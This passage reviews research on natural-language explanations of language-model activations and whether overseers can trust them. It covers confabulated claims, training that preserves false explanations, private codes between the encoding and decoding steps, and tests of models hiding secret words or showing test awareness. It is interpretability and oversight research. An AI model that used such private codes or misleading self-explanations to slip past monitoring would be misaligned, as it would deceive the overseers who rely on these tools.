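In another test with a planted secret, the models had been retrained to give hints about a word without ever saying it. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activations from those of the retrained model and used the forward step to put the difference into words. This revealed the secret word for most of the models.

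### Looking for a hidden signal

Chu and colleagues exposed CycleGAN's hidden dots by adding faint noise to the map. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test on text explanations. They paraphrased them, translated them into French or shuffled their paragraphs, then passed the altered versions to the backward step. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. It would have fallen sharply if the exact words or their order had carried a secret signal.

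This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but it can't rule out one that survives translation. Suppose the two steps had come to use "blue" for red things. The French version would contain *bleu*, the backward step would treat it as it treats "blue", and the FVE would hardly change.

Shortening the explanation to two or three sentences did lower the FVE substantially, as did rewriting it to be coherent, which removed contradictory claims. The researchers expected this because both changes remove information. But contradictory claims can't all be true, so if removing them makes the rebuilt activation worse, some false claims may be helping the backward step.

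They also looked for copying and found that explanations sometimes quoted sentences from the text word for word. The long texts used in training don't fit in an explanation, so the forward step can't copy everything, but copying a sentence or two may still help reconstruction. Overall writing quality declined steadily during training.

### True themes and false details

The explanations contain many confabulations. In the rhyme experiment, one explanation quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. To study such errors, the researchers had Haiku 4.5 read explanations of Opus 4.6's internal states, extract their claims about the input text, and check those claims against the text.

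Claims about themes were true more often than claims about specific details. For a passage about Korean history, "content concerns Joseon dynasty historical records" is a claim about a theme, naming a king is more specific, and giving a supposed quotation is more specific still. Most false claims were at least related to the text. For example, one explanation named a historical chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

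Next, they deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the rebuilt activation became. Deleting a true claim did more damage on average than deleting a false one, so the backward step is somewhat sensitive to whether a claim is true. But deleting a false claim that was related to the text did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. This makes sense if a claim naming the wrong king still helps the backward step rebuild an activation about Korean history. The results for single passages were too noisy to use the backward step as a fact-checker.

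The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while the FVE rose. If false claims increased the reconstruction error much, they should have become rarer.

Checking for repetition was more practical. The researchers generated explanations for the last ten tokens of each text, and claims that appeared at several tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore advise looking for recurring themes in the explanations, giving little weight to any single claim, and confirming anything important by another method, as they did with the training data and the attribution graph.

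Looking for claims that recur across tokens helps remove errors that vary from one token to the next, much as averaging several drawings does for captions. It won't remove an error that the forward step makes on every token, such as one it learned from Claude's guesses. The researchers could show that recurring claims are more reliable only for claims about the input text, because those can be checked against the text. They apply the same rule to claims about what the model was thinking, which they can't check this way.

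## What audits of activation explanations found

Other researchers have since tested how much the reconstruction score depends on whether an explanation is true. In their experiments, mostly on small open models, explanations full of false claims could still score well, and changing a single claim usually made little difference to the score.

### What training removes

The forward step first learns to imitate Claude's guesses. In summer 2026, researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, altered those guesses to see whether later training on reconstruction would undo the changes. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

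One test added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", after the Roman senator Cato, to the end of every guess. The forward step learned to end its explanations the same way, but training on reconstruction removed the sentence completely within 100 steps, about an eighth of the total. In another test, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the guesses themselves, for example by comparing an unfinished list of retailers to the city's merchant networks. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of explanations still mentioned Carthage.

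The explanations were limited to 150 tokens, so a sentence that never changes wastes space that could help the backward step tell activations apart. A false claim can still carry useful information. Suppose texts concern eight countries equally often, and the forward step swaps the countries' names so that each always gets the same wrong name and no two share one. The wrong name carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, as much as the right name would, while the sentence about Carthage carries none. Training on reconstruction therefore favors deleting that sentence but does not favor correcting the countries.

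### Starting from false explanations

For their main experiment, the MATS researchers asked Claude to identify each text's most important features and then write something related but false. For a text advertising a workshop on arpilleras (Latin American textile pictures), Claude wrote that arpilleras came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. They trained one system on these false explanations and another on ordinary guesses.

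At first the false explanations were much less useful for reconstruction. The backward step, working from Claude's own texts, reached an FVE of 0.33 with the false explanations and 0.61 with the ordinary ones. Training on reconstruction then closed nearly all of the gap. To see whether the explanations had also become more accurate, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 split explanations of 1,000 new texts into claims and check each claim against the text.

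| Starting explanations | Final FVE | Plausible claims before training on reconstruction | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The researchers say "plausible" because a claim can fit the text without describing what the model did with it. After the false start, 99.3% of claims were still implausible, but the FVE was only 0.02 lower. With the ordinary start, the share of plausible claims fell by almost two thirds during training.

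This may be partly because Claude usually quoted the end of the text correctly, even when told to make everything up. Explanations typically have three paragraphs, and the last is about the final word of the text. Earlier work had found that deleting this paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while deleting the other two has hardly any effect. When the MATS researchers trained a system to write only the last paragraph, it reached an FVE of 0.67.

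A quick follow-up tested another system, trained to quote the last 64 tokens of the text instead of explaining anything. Its FVE was also 0.67, although its quotations were mostly invented. For a text about paleo recipes, it wrote a new passage about paleo cooking that ended on the right fragment, "macaron". Very different kinds of text can therefore get almost the same score.

These experiments used one small, dated model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's version. Anthropic's system for the much larger Opus 4.6 was more accurate: 64% of its claims about themes fit the text, as did 28% of its claims about named things and 24% of its claims about details. The 7.6% figure therefore doesn't apply to Claude, and a larger model might also recover better from a false start.

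### More useful and less accurate

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* tracked usefulness and accuracy separately while training systems for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. The researchers measured usefulness by having a judge model answer questions about a text from its explanation alone. They then replaced that explanation with one for a closely related text that had a different answer. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" give different answers to the question of who lent the book.

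Before training on reconstruction, the right explanation typically made the correct answer two to three times as probable as the wrong explanation did. Within a few hundred training steps, that ratio rose to between three and eleven. The explanations therefore conveyed more than the general topic.

The explanations also became less reliable. The researchers combined unsupported claims and writing faults into one index, and its correlation with FVE was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. Any two things that rise steadily during training will correlate, so these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The size of the change is more informative. Late in training, the share of claims that the text didn't support, and the share of each explanation that those claims took up, had risen by up to 11 percentage points.

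Results were similarly mixed for the four open-model systems that Anthropic released. Between 76% and 93% of their claims lacked support, but the judge answered 79% to 86% of the classification questions correctly and picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A claim counted as unsupported if the text neither stated nor implied it, so even a correct claim about the model's own reasoning could fail.

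### Rewarding more than a single best guess

The same researchers propose a modified method, Flow-NLA. In the standard method, the backward step makes one guess at the activation. If μ is the average of all the activations that fit an explanation, and every activation has length 1, the lowest average squared error that any guess of length 1 can reach is

2 − 2‖μ‖

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The four directions average to zero, so the best possible error is 2. An explanation that correctly narrows the direction to east or west rules out half the options, but those two also average to zero, so the error stays at 2 and the explanation gets no credit.

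In Flow-NLA, the backward step takes the explanation and a copy of the activation with random noise added, and tries to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, the explanation "east or west" is now enough to identify east. The forward step gets a higher reward when its explanation helps at many noise levels. The table compares the two methods.

| Model | Unsupported claims, standard | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy, standard | Classification accuracy, Flow-NLA |
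|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Writing faults also fell by a third to a half. But most claims still lacked support, and the new reward, like the old one, doesn't check claims against the text. The four-directions example shows why Flow-NLA can reward information that the standard method ignores, but it doesn't show why the extra information should come in true sentences, so the reason for the improvement remains unclear. The results also rest on one AI judge and three fairly small models.

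### Flipping one claim at a time

If the backward step uses a particular claim, changing that claim should make the rebuilt activation worse. Dingeto tested this on 1,517 specific claims from the released system for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model replaced one claim at a time with a false alternative and left the rest unchanged. The original explanations averaged 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

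Only 2.1% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. The edits had to be careful because another editing model often rewrote the surrounding words too, which made claims look about seven times as important as they were.

Dingeto calls the 2% a lower bound because the score reacts weakly even to content that the activation holds. In a control with a topic known to be in the activation, the score detected the topic only 28% of the time. If the flip test missed claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 2.1 / 0.28 = 7.5%. This correction is rough because the control worked differently, but it suggests that most specific claims would still make no difference.

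Other changes to the explanations show what the score does depend on.

| Change to the explanation | Share of the score that remained |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase it | 89% |
| Hide function words, such as "the" | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Hide content words | 4% |

The backward step evidently works from the gist, partly because the activation itself holds few details. After correcting for lucky guesses, probes recovered specific facts from a single activation about 6% of the time and the gist about 18% of the time. When the forward step names a particular king, the activation may not have contained that name.

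Dingeto also tried rewarding the forward step for claims that affect the reconstruction. The reward went up, but results on the flip test did not improve. The forward step had mostly merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed what the reward counted. Generating five explanations and having an outside judge choose the most truthful one lowered the share of false claims only from 74.7% to 68.8%.

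### Private codes in invented stories

The backward step may also depend heavily on a false claim. To study this, Dingeto trained small language models on stories generated from templates, so that the content of each text was known exactly. In one kind of story, a name, a place and an object came before the point where the activation was copied, and an activity and a final discovery came after it.

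In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The explanation put her at a market with a mirror and added that she would paint and find a shell. It scored 0.94, although only the name was right. Changing "Mia" lowered the score by 0.01, while changing "market", "mirror" or "paint" lowered it by 0.10 to 0.14. The model had not yet read what the activity was, so the activation couldn't have held it, and "paint" must have been carrying information about something else.

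All five ordinary training runs developed codes like this. Dingeto exposed them by replacing the backward step with an independent reader that had never trained on the pair's explanations. For the details that carried a code, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from between 53% and 89% to between 8% and 23%. True claims still affected the reconstruction, so the new reader wasn't simply worse at reading. An independent reader trained on differently worded descriptions gave similar results.

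This test is hard to repeat on a real model because it trains a new reader on correct descriptions. A program can write these for invented stories, but nobody has them for real activations. The nearest substitute is a backward step from another system. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Audrey Anurin in which explanations written for one open model still worked with another model's backward step. The loss from the swap was equivalent to 20% to 60% of the gain from training on reconstruction. Part of that loss may come from private conventions and part from differences between the models.

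### Training the model to stay readable

Since rewarding the forward step hadn't worked, Dingeto proposes training the model under study instead. Small extra predictors try to read chosen facts straight from its activations, and the model learns to keep those facts easy to read:

loss = text-prediction loss + w × error of the extra predictors

Here w is the weight on the extra task. The predictors learn from known answers and take the numbers directly as input, so there is no text between the model and the predictors where a code could develop.

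In the invented stories, this removed the codes, and newly trained explanations stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time. The method worked less well on Pythia-160M, a small model trained on ordinary text, where the chosen facts were which of 64 words had appeared recently. The words the explanations named were correct 44% of the time, compared with 6% without the extra training. A probe did much better, and when given one true and one false claim from the explanations, it rated the true one higher about 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. In an adversarial test, false explanations could keep a high reconstruction score, but the probe still caught most of them when they concerned the chosen words.

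For 64 words, the effect on the model's ordinary text prediction was too small to distinguish from zero, but for 512 words, the model gave the correct next token roughly 13% to 18% less probability. Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors, though using them at every tenth step preserved much of it.

The method protects only what someone has chosen in advance, so it can't replace open-ended explanations, which are attractive because they may reveal something nobody thought to look for. Adding it to a finished model requires more training. Dingeto also points out that a model can store a fact in readable form without using it.

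### Recognising a state and choosing the true account

Denamganaï attributes the weakness of the score to a difference between training and oversight. In training, the forward step describes one activation and the backward step rebuilds it, so a description never has to rule anything out. In oversight, a person has to use the explanation to decide which of several accounts of the activation is true, and training on reconstruction may not help much with that.

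The experiment mentioned near the start used the backward step as the judge. It rebuilt an activation from each account, and the account whose rebuilt activation was closer to the real one won. This should favour the explanations, because the test uses the real activation and a judge that trained with the forward step, while a human overseer never sees the real activation and had no such training. The right account won all 320 comparisons with accounts from other conversations, but only 60.2% of those with versions containing one false claim. The 60.2% figure, from 35 conversations, has a standard error of 6.7 points and a 95% interval of 47.1% to 72.8%.

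Falsifying one claim in an explanation barely changed the reconstruction error, measured as the angle between the rebuilt and real activations. That angle was already about 22 degrees, and falsifying a claim, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright", added an average of 0.06 degrees. Lightly rewording an explanation while keeping every claim added 1.78 degrees, and using an explanation from another conversation added 23.86. The score therefore penalized a change of wording more than a false claim.

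The 60.2% has a weakness besides the small sample. Denamganaï assumes that the original explanation is true, but the other audits found that most claims made by systems for this model are false or unsupported. If the original claim was false too, neither version deserved to win. Suppose the original claim was true in only half the cases, and the judge was right by chance half the time in the rest. It would then have chosen correctly in

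(0.602 − 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.5 ≈ 70%

of the cases with a true original. The judge may thus be better at telling true from false than the headline figure suggests. Checking the original claims against the conversations would settle this. The tiny angles are more robust, since they show that changing one claim barely moves the reconstruction whichever version is true.

All the claims in this test were about the conversation, which an overseer could read. The test doesn't cover claims about what the model planned or intended, and the backward step might be more or less accurate on those.

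### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstruction score can't help with such claims. In their terms, a good reconstruction shows that an explanation is sufficient, because it contains enough to recover the activation, but not that it is faithful, which would require it to correctly describe the activation's role in producing the output.

An explanation might say that a state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words may be enough to locate the state. If so, deleting the second claim, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might hardly change the score. Changing the state itself and watching what the model writes would be a much better test of what the state does.

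Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which might suggest that the score favours truth. Šekrst and Geld reply that the claims' closeness to the text's content explains the result equally well. True claims about a text are usually closest to its content, related false claims are further away, and unrelated ones are furthest. Deleting true claims did the most damage, and deleting unrelated ones did the least. All the deleted claims were also about the text, so the test provides no evidence about claims like the one about softening bad news.

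They also question the advice to treat explanations as hypotheses and check them another way, because in an ordinary model there is no known answer to check against for hidden goals, deception or the suspicion of being tested. Anthropic's experiments on test awareness show that some internal state differs between tests and normal use, but that state might represent artificial-looking prompts rather than a belief about being tested.

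Šekrst and Geld suggest three safeguards:

- Researchers should test a sample of claims about what a state does by changing the state and observing the model.
- Explanations should separate the content that identifies a state from claims about its purpose, so that readers know which part the score supports.
- Developers should publish the error rate for claims that people can check and treat it as a minimum for those they can't. Audits should require stronger evidence than exploratory research does.

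Šekrst and Geld's argument is philosophical, and their example assumes that the claim about purpose adds nothing to the reconstruction. The flip test gives the argument some support, but only for claims about texts. Anthropic has also run the kind of experiment they want, editing explanations and using the results to change what the model wrote. Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments show a state affecting behaviour, but they don't accept that the state is the "belief" the explanation describes.

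They worry more about how people outside the field will read the explanations. Anthropic's announcement describes the method as turning Claude's "thoughts" into text. A regulator who takes this literally might treat an explanation as Claude's testimony, or treat the lack of a suspicious explanation as proof that Claude did nothing wrong.

### Where the findings conflict

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but both later studies of training found that accuracy got worse. The studies used different models, judges and standards for a false claim, and the later ones limited explanations to 150 tokens instead of about 500. Part of the disagreement arises because the index in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* includes writing faults, which Anthropic's researchers also saw increase.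 None of the three studies found that standard training from the usual starting point made explanations more accurate.

The evidence on private codes is more reassuring. Anthropic's researchers found little sign of a hidden signal when they reworded explanations. Denamganaï found that rewriting by an outside model typically lowered the score by only 2.1% of the difference between one conversation's explanation and another's. A code that used "market" to mean "forest" could survive rewording. But if the released Qwen system relied on many such words, flipping them should have lowered its score, which rarely happened.

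The independent-reader test has confirmed private codes only in the invented stories. Codes probably develop easily there because each detail comes from a short list of words that the two steps can reassign. Without the extra training, 48% of the words named in Pythia-160M's explanations affected the reconstruction, though only 6% were correct. This is a warning sign of a private code, but a false word can also help the reconstruction because it is close to the truth.

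The best defence of the explanations is that readers can use them for themes and leads. The judge answered about four in five questions correctly from explanations in which most claims lacked support. A false lead also wastes little time when someone can check it. If one lead in ten is right and each takes an hour to check, a real finding takes about ten hours. That is time well spent if the finding is a fault in a model's training data, like the one Anthropic's researchers discovered after the Russian replies.

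The audits mostly measured whether explanations described the text correctly, but an overseer learns nothing new from a theme that is already plain in the text. Anurin's experiment, as Denamganaï summarises it, suggests that much of the reconstruction quality comes from ordinary summaries of the prompt. The explanations are most valuable when they reveal something researchers can confirm but couldn't see in the text. An explanation that describes a model as intending to deceive its user could still prompt an investigation, but its reconstruction score would be no reason to believe it.
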